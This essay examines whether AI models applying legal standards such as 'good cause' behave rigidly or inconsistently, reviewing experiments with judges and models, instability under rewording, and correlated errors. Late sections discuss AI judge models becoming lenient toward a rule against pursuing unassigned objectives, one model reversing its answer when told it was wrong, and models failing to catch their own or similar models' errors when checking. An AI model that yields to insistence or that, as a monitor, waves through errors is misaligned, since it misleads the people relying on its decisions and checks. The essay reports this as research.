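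*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also supports the claim about consistency. It suggests that a model reviewing other models' answers would give more predictable feedback than human reviewers. But it warns that a model may keep to the core meaning of a word and miss unusual cases that a varied group of people would catch. Among a thousand officers, a few might accept that someone whose violent partner hides the post has good cause. A model that mainly recognises hospital stays and funerals would be more consistent than the officers, but it would read the statute too narrowly. It would have moved from weighing cases towards strictness without being instructed to.

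Deciding the waiver entirely by judgement is consistent with the idea of law. Schauer argues that a legal system could rely very little on rules about outcomes. Its rules could set up decision-makers and define which disputes they may hear, but leave the results to them. A police officer told only to "ensure safe driving" works under this kind of arrangement.

Schauer, however, defends rules more as a way of allocating power than as a way of achieving consistency. He thinks people often overstate the arguments from certainty and predictability. If lawmakers tell an officer to ensure safe driving, she can decide how fast is too fast and which speeding drivers deserve to be excused. If they instead tell her to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles per hour and no one else, they keep both decisions for themselves.

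Replacing many officers with one model strengthens this reason for rules. Each of the agency's officers had discretion over about a thousand files a year, while the model has discretion over all one million. Legislators who distrust the model, its developer or the official who writes the prompt have the same reason to make a rule as legislators who distrust a police force. Sheppard identifies a related loss in negligence cases. Jurors take part in government when they apply the standard of reasonable care, and replacing them with a machine ends that participation, however good the machine's answers are.

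The reversed thesis is therefore a strong argument against rules meant to make many people agree, but a much weaker one against rules meant to limit whoever decides. It also assumes that real models resemble the weighing model more than the strict one. Researchers can check this assumption by giving models cases like the paramedic's, where the usual test gives an unjust result.

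## Do models apply standards rigidly?

The car crash case, which Wyoming decides by a rule and South Dakota by a standard, can show whether a decision-maker is rigid, because Kansas law caps the badly injured passenger's damages and Nebraska law does not. In half the versions of the case, the legal test leads to Kansas law. A decision-maker who considers only the legal test will impose the cap, while one who also cares about the result has a reason to look for a way to avoid it.

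In law, formalism means deciding a case by the stated legal test alone, regardless of whether the result is just. Legal realists argue that judges often depart from the test for moral or practical reasons, and many realists think judges should.

### Sixty-one judges and one model

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave the case to 61 US federal judges. Each judge stood in for a fictional colleague who had fallen ill. The judge had 50 minutes to read the colleague's findings, a memorandum from each side and the law the memoranda cited.

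Klerman and Spamann varied three things, each in two ways, to produce eight versions of the case. The court sat either in Wyoming, under its rule, or in South Dakota, under its "most significant relationship" standard. The crash happened in Kansas while both friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. The file made either the passenger or the driver more likeable, for instance by describing them as caring for a sick aunt rather than working as a bouncer. The researchers designated the state of the crash as the legally correct answer for the Wyoming court, and the state where both friends lived as the correct answer for the South Dakota court.

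The judges gave the designated answer 52% of the time, barely more often than chance. Ten of the 13 judges under the rule gave it, compared with 22 of the 48 under the standard. Lawyers would expect a gap in that direction, but so few judges worked under the rule that Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do. Which party was more likeable had no detectable effect.

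In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the same documents to GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. They ran each of the eight versions 25 times, and GPT-5 gave the designated answer in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard. It did so again when they told it that it was in an experiment and that they had chosen the parties' characteristics deliberately.

Those 200 runs cover only eight versions of one dispute, and only four of them involve the standard. Running each version 25 times mainly shows that GPT-5 answers it consistently, and gives much less evidence of how the model would treat other disputes under the same standard.

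### Was there only one right answer?

Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard has a single correct answer in this case. The standard comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. Judges applying it consider where the injury and the careless conduct happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. A comment adds that if both parties live in one state, that state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship for damages.

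The file contained two South Dakota decisions that applied the law of the state where both parties lived. But one side argued in its memorandum that the harm in those cases was spread over several states, while this crash and its injuries happened in one. That side also cited a Hawaii court that had applied Hawaii law to a New York couple's accident, partly because the couple had bought insurance through a Hawaii car-rental agency. The Restatement even allows a court to consider which state has the better law.

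One judge used this freedom to choose Kansas, where the crash happened, over Nebraska, where both friends had lived. The judge noted that the hospital, the rental car and some inherited property were also in Kansas, and called the argument from the shared home "trivial". The opinion also wrongly suggested that the driver had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there. Posner and Saran are still not sure that a court would be wrong to choose the place of the accident. If that choice is acceptable, the judges made fewer errors than a reader would infer from the 52% figure, and GPT-5 may have treated a permissive standard as a rule that courts must always choose the state of the shared home.

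Klerman and Spamann explained such a rule differently. They thought South Dakota's courts had already decided so many cases this way that the shared home had "morphed into a rule", much as Holmes expected to happen with repeated negligence cases. In their view, GPT-5 followed a rule that judges had made, as a careful lower court would.

GPT-5's 200 answers fit both accounts. In one opinion, it acknowledged that the crash and injuries were in Kansas, but reasoned that these links alone did not control the question of damages. It also distinguished the Hawaii case. This reads like weighing, but a model could write the same paragraph even if the shared home alone decided its answer. A better test would keep the shared home fixed and move the other links to the accident state one at a time, to see whether and when GPT-5 changed its answer.

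### Other models and other mistakes

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with seven more models. Some are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The table shows how often each model gave the designated answer.

| Decision-maker | Gave the designated answer | Rule compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 100% | No difference |
| Gemini 3 Pro (reasoning) | 100% | No difference |
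| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 92% | More often under the rule |
| GPT-4o | 90% | More often under the rule |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 79% | No clear difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick (reasoning) | 75% | More often under the rule |
| 61 federal judges | 52% | More often under the rule, but not significantly |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | No clear difference |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Always under the standard, never under the rule |

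GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both friends lived, even in Wyoming, where the law required it to use the place of the accident. Its score looks like guesswork, although its answers were completely consistent. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may have a bias towards the shared home whatever the governing law. If so, it applied one rule of its own in both states. Tested only in South Dakota, GPT-4.1 would have received a perfect score for applying a standard, which is a reason for caution about GPT-5's perfect score there. However, GPT-5 correctly switched to the place of the accident in Wyoming, so it was at least responding to the law in the file.

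GPT-4o behaved more like the judges. Its 21 wrong answers all came under the South Dakota standard, in versions where the designated answer imposed the cap. Seven of those opinions cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for choosing its law. The judges also seemed to avoid the cap. When the standard pointed to Kansas, only 6 of 23 applied Kansas law. When the Wyoming rule pointed to Kansas, 3 of 5 did, and the other two invoked an exception for public policy. Posner and Saran suggest that a vague standard gave the judges "cover" to do what they thought was just.

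Confusion explains many of the departures from the designated answer, though a wish to do justice may explain some. Of the 17 judges who avoided the cap under the standard, none mentioned it, and nine reasoned that the friends lived in different states because they counted a move that one friend made after the crash. The law goes by where people lived on the day of the accident. Another nine judges made the opposite choice, applying Kansas law and its cap to a Kansas crash when the designated answer was Nebraska. GPT-4o made the mistake of counting the later move in 12 of its 21 wrong answers.

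Answers to simpler questions also show signs of rigidity. When Patel and colleagues asked how many hours' notice a landlord should reasonably give before entering a home for repairs, most of the 26 models they tested answered 24, while people's answers varied much more. The models may have learned the figure from leases and tenancy laws. But the researchers told the models to answer without reasoning, and the question gave no details about the tenant, the repair or any emergency, so a model that answered 24 might still accept two hours' notice for a burst pipe.

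Some earlier research suggests that a norm's purpose affects models' judgements. When people judge whether someone broke a ban on shoes, they consider both the ban's wording and its purpose of keeping the floor clean. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* reports that models' judgements correlate very highly with people's in studies of this kind. However, the test cases were already online when developers trained the models, so the models may have learned some of the answers.

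### An earlier test with a war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran had already tested GPT-4o on a harder case in which judges' sympathies made a large difference. The case came from Spamann and Klöhn (2016), *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, which adapted an appeal from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically towards the crimes. An earlier decision in the file either required this proof or rejected the requirement. The general was either a Croat who regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal.

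The earlier decision had no detectable effect on the 31 federal judges who took part, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percent. The judges' written reasons never mentioned either man's character. A group of law professors had predicted that the earlier decision would matter more than the general's character. When Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students, the students followed the earlier decision and largely ignored the general's character.

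In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that GPT-4o resembled the students more than the judges. They ran it 25 times on each of the four versions of the case. When the earlier decision supported conviction and the general was the remorseful Croat, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the students did so about 91% of the time and the judges about 40%. The earlier decision was persuasive rather than binding, so the judges could lawfully depart from it.

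Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They told it that real judges often consider sympathy, and it replied that the general's later work for peace did not reduce his guilt. They told it to decide as a legal realist, and it upheld the same conviction on policy grounds. The general's character affected the result only when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, and by their account the model was then harder on the sympathetic man.

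Posner and Saran offer two explanations for this resistance. Developers may have trained models to respect the law, or the models may have absorbed what Posner and Saran call the official story, in which judges just apply rules. Judges keep sympathy out of their opinions, so a model trained on those opinions would learn only the reasons judges state. The second explanation is plausible but incomplete, since models also train on much writing by legal realists, and GPT-4o did mention the damages cap in the car-crash case.

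The set-up also partly explains the war-crimes result. GPT-4o could not process the longest documents, so it worked from summaries that may have left out subtle cues about the general. Posner and Saran also gave the full documents to newer models, using eight combinations of model and randomness setting. The models favoured the sympathetic general in three combinations and the other man in one. Most of the newer models still behaved more like students than judges.

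### Real criminal cases

Both experiments use a single dispute with small variations. Posner and Saran are now working on real cases, and *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) already tests models on many real cases. The researchers collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries and used 128 to evaluate models. For each case, the models received evidence, background, possible statutes and comparable decisions, but not the outcome. They had to choose the charge, the type of outcome and the sentence.

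Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for every case. One followed what the court actually decided. A rigid version applied the matching statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances, while an ungrounded version argued from the story of the case without proper legal support. The researchers then measured which of the three was closest to the model's outcome and sentence. A model missed if its answer was closest to the rigid or the ungrounded version. They summarised the direction of its misses in one score:

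lean = (rigid misses − ungrounded misses) ÷ all misses

A score of +1 means every miss was rigid, and −1 means every miss was ungrounded. The table shows numbers of cases, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Closest to the court | Rigid misses | Ungrounded misses | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | +0.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | +0.54 |
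| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |

The top four are commercial models, and their misses lean towards the rigid side. The other three are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and their misses lean the other way. GPT-5.6 has the most rigid lean, but its score is based on only eight misses, about 6% of the cases. The margin of error is ±0.45, so its true lean could be as low as +0.3. Gemini's score is compatible with no lean.

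A model can also have a high lean without often being rigid. GPT-5.6 gave seven rigid judgments, while Gemma, which leans the other way, gave 26. The commercial models made far fewer ungrounded mistakes than the open-weight ones, so rigid mistakes make up a larger share of their mistakes. An agency that replaced Gemma with GPT-5.6 could expect fewer rigid decisions as well as fewer ungrounded ones.

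A model's lean also depends on the system it runs in, so whoever builds that system partly decides how rigid the model is. On its own, Qwen leaned towards ungrounded judgments (−0.34). When Tu and colleagues ran the same model inside a system that searches legal sources in several steps, it leaned towards rigid ones (+0.84). Its ungrounded misses fell from 39 to 2, while its rigid misses rose slightly, from 19 to 23.

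These results count against the idea that current models apply open-ended law rigidly in most cases. Judges in many countries have wide discretion over sentencing, yet GPT-5.6 usually came closest to the court's decision. But the test compares outcomes rather than reasoning, and it treats the recorded decision as correct even where another court might reasonably have decided differently. The cases also came from public recordings, so a model might have recognised a well-known case from its training data even though the researchers changed the participants' names.

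### Is formalism a fault?

Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* says people want a judge to apply the law whether or not she likes the outcome, and to set aside her sympathy for one party or dislike of another. This view favours formalism. The judges in the war-crimes experiment fell short of it. A general's conviction depended heavily on whether he was a remorseful Croat or a scornful Serb, although the legal question was the same. Their written reasons left this out, so a real defendant could not have challenged it on appeal.

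Posner and Saran discuss another example in favour of formalism, a study of bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. State law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges did, and using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them departed from the law by also considering how serious the alleged crime was, which sent people to jail unnecessarily.

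Realists answer that few laws reduce to one measurable risk and that legislators cannot foresee every case. Posner and Saran argue that judges who bend the law prevent absurd or unpopular results, which helps preserve public confidence in the law. Their best example is the damages cap. Avoiding the cap reflects a moral view that injured people deserve full compensation, whether or not they are likeable. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps. The Kansas court did so in 2019, about a year after Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment, holding that the cap violated the right to a jury trial.

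Posner also argues from the resemblance between models and students. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. But students may be worse than judges at most of the job and still better at following one earlier decision in an artificial exercise, so he and Saran go too far in thinking the resemblance decisively contradicts the idea that GPT-4o was the better judge. Experience can teach judges when they should depart from a rule, but it can also teach them shortcuts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees can accurately model judges' bail decisions using only a few facts about each case.

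Formalists and realists disagree most when the law is clear and its result is harsh, as when the Wyoming rule leads to the Kansas cap. They have less to disagree about under a standard, because a standard requires the decision-maker to consider the circumstances. A model that refuses to waive the paramedic's deadline because work is never an excuse has replaced "good cause" with a narrower test, which a formalist should reject as firmly as a realist. The evidence that models do this is limited to GPT-4.1's reliance on the shared home, perhaps the 24 hours' notice, and a minority of the real criminal cases.

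Sometimes a standard permits more than one answer, and neither formalism nor realism settles which is right. Posner said in the lecture that he wanted a human to "flip the coin" in these cases, because the public could then dispute the result. If South Dakota's standard allows either state's law, the judges could reasonably disagree about which to apply. They divided 22 to 26, while GPT-5 took the same side all 100 times.

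## Does one model decide like cases alike?

The thesis that one model turns a standard into a rule assumes that the model has one pattern of decisions. This held for GPT-5 in the car-crash experiment, where its answer never changed across repeated runs. But an applicant's result at the agency could change while her circumstances stay the same if officials run her file again, reword the question they put to the model, add other instructions to the prompt, or switch to a newer model.

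A good test checks that a model's answers change with the relevant facts and stay the same otherwise. A model should probably refuse the paramedic if she knew about her shift two months ahead, but its answer should not depend on whether an official ended the question with "yes or no?" or "no or yes?". Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found models whose answers stayed the same even when the relevant facts changed. They asked 15 models whether insurance policies covered 138 different losses, and three of the models gave the same answer to all 138.

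### Running the same file twice

One way to test whether a model decides like cases alike is to give it the same case repeatedly, which avoids any dispute about whether two cases are alike. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) did this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, using 500 US appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used a model to condense each decision to five paragraphs containing the facts and the best argument for each side, and changed the names because the tested models had probably seen the original opinions in training. Then they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 about each case 20 times.

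Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its answers, to zero should make the software always pick the most probable next piece of text. At that setting, Claude 3.5 still gave mixed answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. An agency can't count on this setting to make its decisions repeatable.

The companies keep their systems private, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only suggest causes. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy service may divide up the work differently each time, which can change the order. If two words are almost equally probable, that tiny difference can decide which one comes next, and the rest of the model's reasoning builds on that word.

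The percentages are high partly because panels of experienced judges had split on these questions, and because one differing answer in 20 was enough to count a question as unstable. Most waiver requests would be easier. But if 20,000 of the agency's million requests were this hard, and its model were as unstable as GPT-4o, repeated runs could produce different answers for about 8,600 people.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how the model weighed the arguments. In one case, all three models sometimes found that a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary and sometimes found that it didn't. Two officers who disagreed like this might both be within their discretion, but it is harder to defend one decision-maker who reaches both results on the same file, because nothing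 about the applicant explains the difference. Virginia's supreme court removed a judge for settling a child custody question with a coin toss.

The study gives little support for the idea that a model wavers only when a case is close, which would let officials use the wavering as a signal to look at the file themselves. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected if their instability were unrelated. Most of the instability was specific to one model, so it is weak evidence that the case is close.

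All three models date from 2024. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tried o1, an early reasoning model, on 50 of the questions, and it gave mixed answers on 28% of them. It was probably more consistent than GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had fixed o1's temperature at 1, which adds randomness. GPT-5's identical answers also suggest that newer models are more consistent, but those answers all concern a single dispute.

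### Asking the same question in other words

The insurance study also tested the effect of wording. Purushothama and colleagues put each of their 138 cases to each model in nine ways, keeping the facts and the policy the same. They reversed the order of "yes" and "no", offered lettered options, or asked whether the model agreed that the policy did not cover the loss. One of their examples comes from a case that Judge Newsom considered, in which a contractor whose policy covered "landscaping" had installed an in-ground trampoline.

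The 15 models and 138 cases made 2,070 combinations, and all nine wordings produced the same verdict in only nine of them. Some wordings contain double negatives that people also find confusing, but when the researchers left out the four most disruptive wordings, the remaining five still agreed in only a third of the combinations. One large Llama model's share of verdicts for the policyholder changed by 44 percentage points when the question switched from whether it agreed that the policy covers the loss to whether it agreed that the policy doesn't.

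The researchers chose mostly older or lightly trained models to test a claim that a lot of training text is enough to make a model a good guide to ordinary meaning. GPT-4, the most thoroughly trained of them, did better, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of its 138 cases. The results show that a model's answer can change with the wording, but they are probably a poor estimate of how often this happens with a 2026 model.

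Other researchers have found the same weakness with different methods. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Choi (2025) tested various models on 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues report that the models' answers depended considerably on the phrasing. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) showed that very subtle changes to a judge's question could lead chatbots to opposite results. They worry that a judge could keep rewording a question, perhaps without meaning to, until a chatbot gave the answer she already favoured.

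Waldon and colleagues also describe experiments by Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who asked ChatGPT Newsom's question about the trampoline 100 times. It answered yes 68 times and gave a qualified "could be" the other 32 times, so its answers varied mostly in how firm the yes was. But when Lee and Egbert told ChatGPT it was wrong and asked again, it answered that landscaping typically does *not* include installing such a trampoline. Coan and Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024) likewise reports that models' answers are highly sensitive to counterarguments.

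It can be good for a model to respond to counterarguments. An applicant who points out on appeal that her hospital had no post room has given it a reason to reconsider. But if applicants can also get a refusal reversed just by insisting that it was wrong, waivers will go to the people who argue most.

An agency can protect itself from some of this by fixing one wording of the question for everyone, but it can't control how people word their letters. Two people whose post went to an old address will describe it differently, and one of them may have a lawyer who has learned which phrases succeed. Purushothama and colleagues varied the question but not the story, so we can't tell from their results how much the wording of the story would matter.

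### Adding other instructions

An agency's prompt would probably contain many instructions besides the words "good cause". Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied how models apply a rule when it appears alongside others. They simplified 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Six models judged whether a chatbot's replies in 500 conversations had broken the rules. In one condition the model was given a single rule, and in the other it was given all 57 and gave a verdict on each.

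When the models were given the full set of 57 rules instead of a single rule, the rate at which they found violations changed significantly for 37 to 45 of the rules (64.9% to 78.9%), depending on the model. Almost all of the changes were towards leniency. In one conversation, a tired parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old and didn't want a lecture about consulting doctors. The chatbot gave doses and said that in the parent's place it would probably try it. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no major violations when it was given the full set.

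Many of the largest shifts were in rules about style, such as "be warm", where leniency does little harm. But all six models also became more lenient about a rule that OpenAI meant as a hard limit, which forbids a model to pursue objectives other than those it has been given. The surrounding text had made this rule less entrenched. The facts of each conversation were the same in both conditions, so the models had not become more responsive to the facts.

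Lawyers would not object to every such shift, because they also read a provision in light of the whole text. A reply that looks too long under "be concise" may look acceptable when another rule asks for thoroughness. Liao and colleagues object that a model settles these interactions silently, while lawmakers and courts usually make them explicit.

They also compared each model's verdict on the whole set of rules with the verdict implied by its separate judgements, counting a single broken rule as a violation of the set. The two conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40–80% when it had 57. Some of that increase is expected because more checks create more chances for error. If a model wrongly found a violation in 2% of separate checks, and the mistakes were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 68% of conversations. The separate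 judgements may therefore be too strict, and the conflict alone doesn't show which verdict is right. Either way, officials could change many outcomes by deciding whether to ask about the whole set at once or about each rule separately.

This study included models from 2026, so the problem persists in newer models. There is also no simple remedy. Making a model go through the rules one by one reduced the conflicts for three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and increased them for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Rewriting the rules to state their own priorities and exceptions worked better, but the researchers tried it on only one model. The two best rewrites removed the conflict in about a fifth of the test conversations and created a new one in 4%.

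### Measuring disagreement

An agency that wants to know how much room its wording leaves needs a way to measure disagreement. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give several interpreters the same rule and the same case and calculate the entropy of their verdicts:

*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict *y*, and the sum runs over all the verdicts. With two possible verdicts, *D* is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly.

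Suppose five models judge whether an old address is good cause, and three say yes and two say no. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so *D* = (0.6 × 0.737) + (0.4 × 1.322) ≈ 0.97. If only one model says no, *D* is about 0.72, so a single dissenter raises the score most of the way to 0.97. If all five refuse, *D* is 0, even if they wrongly refuse the paramedic, because entropy measures agreement and not accuracy.

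He and colleagues used a panel of five open-weight models and 56 rules adapted from principles Anthropic had published for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%.

They then tried to reduce the disagreement with twelve instructions on how to interpret the rules, based on principles judges use to read statutes, such as keeping closely to the words or reading them broadly to serve their purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with one about humanity's benefit. An article in Lawfare about using AI in constitutional cases argues that choosing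 an interpretive instruction itself takes moral and political judgement.

Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. For this test, He and colleagues replaced the panel with one model under each of the twelve instructions, and used a different set of disputed rules. Average entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096 when a rule that replies must "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation, property and so on was changed to say that they must "not infringe upon" these things. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but I think there is one. The new wording requires less, which makes it easier to apply. A soup recipe plainly doesn't infringe upon anyone's privacy, but someone could argue about whether it respects everyone's privacy.

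An agency that rewrote "good cause" until every interpreter agreed could also end up with a short list of accepted excuses. The interpreters would then agree because officials had written a rule, much as Facebook did for its moderators.

### Replacing the model

The agency will eventually want a newer model. In the car-crash experiment, moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would have reversed every result under Wyoming's rule and none under South Dakota's standard. Changing supplier can matter as much. On Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's hard questions, any two of the three main models agreed only 70–79% of the time, although some of that disagreement comes from each model's own instability.

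A retraining experiment by Liao and colleagues shows how officials could miss such a change. They trained one model, Gemma, to make its verdicts on the full set of rules match its judgements on each rule separately. Afterwards, 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set had changed, but only 3.7% of its judgements on single rules. Officials who had checked the new version one rule at a time would have seen almost no difference. The researchers were trying to change the verdicts on the full set, though, so an ordinary update might change far fewer of them.

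An agency that relied on a commercial chatbot might not know when the chatbot had changed. Waldon and colleagues point out that developers add hidden instructions to the user's question and can alter them without telling anyone. An agency that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would control both the weights and the instructions.

Changing to a new version of the model weakens the thesis less than a model that decides the same case differently from run to run. If the old model gave every applicant with an old address a waiver through June and the new one refuses them all from July, these applicants are still treated alike at any given time. The switch works like an amendment to a rule, though the people who make it may not realize this.

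### Rigid and unpredictable

An unstable model can be as rigid as a written rule without being as predictable. In the insurance study, a small Llama model's answers depended on the wording of the question rather than the facts of the claim. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, it answered in all 138 cases that the policy did not cover the loss. Yet in 135 of those cases, at least one of the other eight wordings produced the opposite verdict.

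Larger models show this fault much less, and most of their instability is probably confined to close cases and awkward wording. In those cases, the instability affects the agency and the applicant differently. Suppose a model grants a waiver for an old address in 14 runs out of 20, and 10,000 people apply with almost exactly that story. If each run independently has a 70% chance of granting the waiver, the agency will grant about 7,000 and will rarely miss that figure by more than 100. Officials can therefore forecast their budget very accurately, but no applicant can know whether she will get a waiver.

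The agency could fix this by running each file 21 times and taking the majority verdict. An applicant with a 70% chance of a waiver on a single run would then get it about 97% of the time, while a 30% chance would fall to about 3%. Decisions would be far more consistent because the procedure would turn the model's moderate tendencies, right or wrong, into near-rules.

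## What happens to errors when one model decides every case?

Running a model several times on each file and taking the majority verdict makes it more consistent, but its verdicts can still be wrong. To count errors, suppose that each of the agency's million requests has a right answer on which its most experienced officials would agree. This assumption fails for some requests, because "good cause" may permit either result, but it fits the many where one answer is plainly wrong. Replacing 1,000 officers with one model could then leave the expected number of errors unchanged but make bad years much worse and second checks much less likely to catch errors.

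### Bias, noise and total error

Statisticians often measure error by squaring each mistake and averaging the squares, so that large mistakes count for more than small ones. The total divides exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their spread. Suppose an applicant's illness should excuse a delay of 10 days, and the officers' answers on her file would average 12 days with a standard deviation of 6. Their bias is 2 and their noise is 6, so their mean squared error is 2² + 6² = 40. A model that always answers 12 days has the same bias but no noise, so its mean squared error is only 4. A model that always answers 17 days is just as consistent, but its mean squared error is 49, higher than the officers' 40. A perfectly consistent model has a lower mean squared error than these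 officers only if its answer is within about 6.3 days of the right one.

The formula also works for yes-or-no decisions. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 officers would grant a waiver to someone whose letter went to an old address. If granting is right and each wrong refusal counts as an error of 1, the bias is 0.4 and its square is 0.16. The squared noise is 0.24, and the two add up to 0.40, the share of these applicants whom the officers wrongly refuse. A model that always grants the waiver has no bias or noise, while one that always refuses has no noise but a squared bias of 1.

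An average over all requests can hide a model's bias. If a model grants two days too many for illness and two days too few for bereavement, and the two kinds of request are equally common, its average error is zero although every decision is wrong. Auditors therefore need to calculate bias separately for each kind of request.

### Errors that arrive together

The agency also needs to know how far its yearly total could stray from the number it expects. Let σ² be the variance of the error in a single decision, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two decisions. The variance of the average of *n* errors is then:

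σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

Each of the *n* errors contributes σ² to the variance of their sum, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ². Dividing this variance by *n*² gives the variance of the average error.

If the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of the average error is σ²/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. If they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), every decision repeats the same error, and the variance stays at σ² however many decisions there are. Even with ρ = 0.01, the average error over a million decisions varies about as much as it would over 100 independent ones.

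Suppose each of the million decisions has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The agency should expect 50,000 errors, with a standard deviation of about 218. Now suppose instead that the requests fall into 20 types of 50,000 each, such as hospital stays, bereavements and old addresses. For each type, the model has an independent 5% chance of getting every request wrong, and otherwise it gets them all right. The agency should still expect 50,000 errors, since on average the model gets one type in 20 wrong.

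| | Independent errors | One model, 20 types |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 218 | about 48,700 |
| Chance of no errors | practically zero | 36% |
| Chance of 100,000 errors or more | practically zero | 26% |

The 5% chance for each type describes the agency's uncertainty before it adopts the model. Once the weights and prompt are fixed, the model either mishandles bereavements or doesn't, and deciding more requests won't average out the fault. An appeals office with enough staff to correct 60,000 wrong decisions a year would always cope with the independent errors, but there is about a one-in-four chance that the model would give it at least 100,000 to correct.

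Real deciders fall between these two extremes. A model will rarely get every request of one type wrong, and officers' errors aren't independent. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan point to research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Officers who share such a prejudice will make many of the same mistakes.

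### When the same model checks its own decisions

Agencies usually catch errors by having a second person review the file. If the first decisions contain 50,000 errors and an independent second reader also errs 5% of the time, both readers will be wrong on only about 2,500 requests. But if the second reader is the same model with the same prompt, it may repeat nearly all 50,000 errors.

Those two figures are close to the limits of what a second reader can do. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies a classical result about two checkers to AI oversight. The share of cases that both get wrong can't exceed the error rate of the better one, and it can't fall below the product of their error rates unless one tends to be right where the other is wrong. If both readers have the same error rate *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share they both get wrong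 is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The paper measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models that judged the same factual claims. At that correlation, a second reader with a 5% error rate would miss about 14,400 of the agency's 50,000 errors, nearly six times as many as a reader whose errors were independent of the first's.

All these figures assume that someone resolves every disagreement correctly. The independent reader would disagree with about 47,500 wrong decisions and about 47,500 right ones, so someone would have to decide 95,000 disputed files. The disagreement doesn't show which reader made the mistake.

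Experiments support the worry about self-checking, although none used legal decisions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge and then judge whether solutions were correct. They measured how much the share of correct answers would rise if a system kept only the solutions the checking model accepted. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own work and usually largest when it checked a model from a different family. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

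Stronger models had the same problem. Training in step-by-step reasoning made models better at checking the work of other model families but worse at checking their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already look for mistakes while solving a problem, so a second pass finds little that the first missed. They also found that checking helps most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where an answer can be much easier to test than to find, and less where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. Checking probably also helps less with judging excuses, because there is no shortcut for testing whether an excuse was rightly refused.

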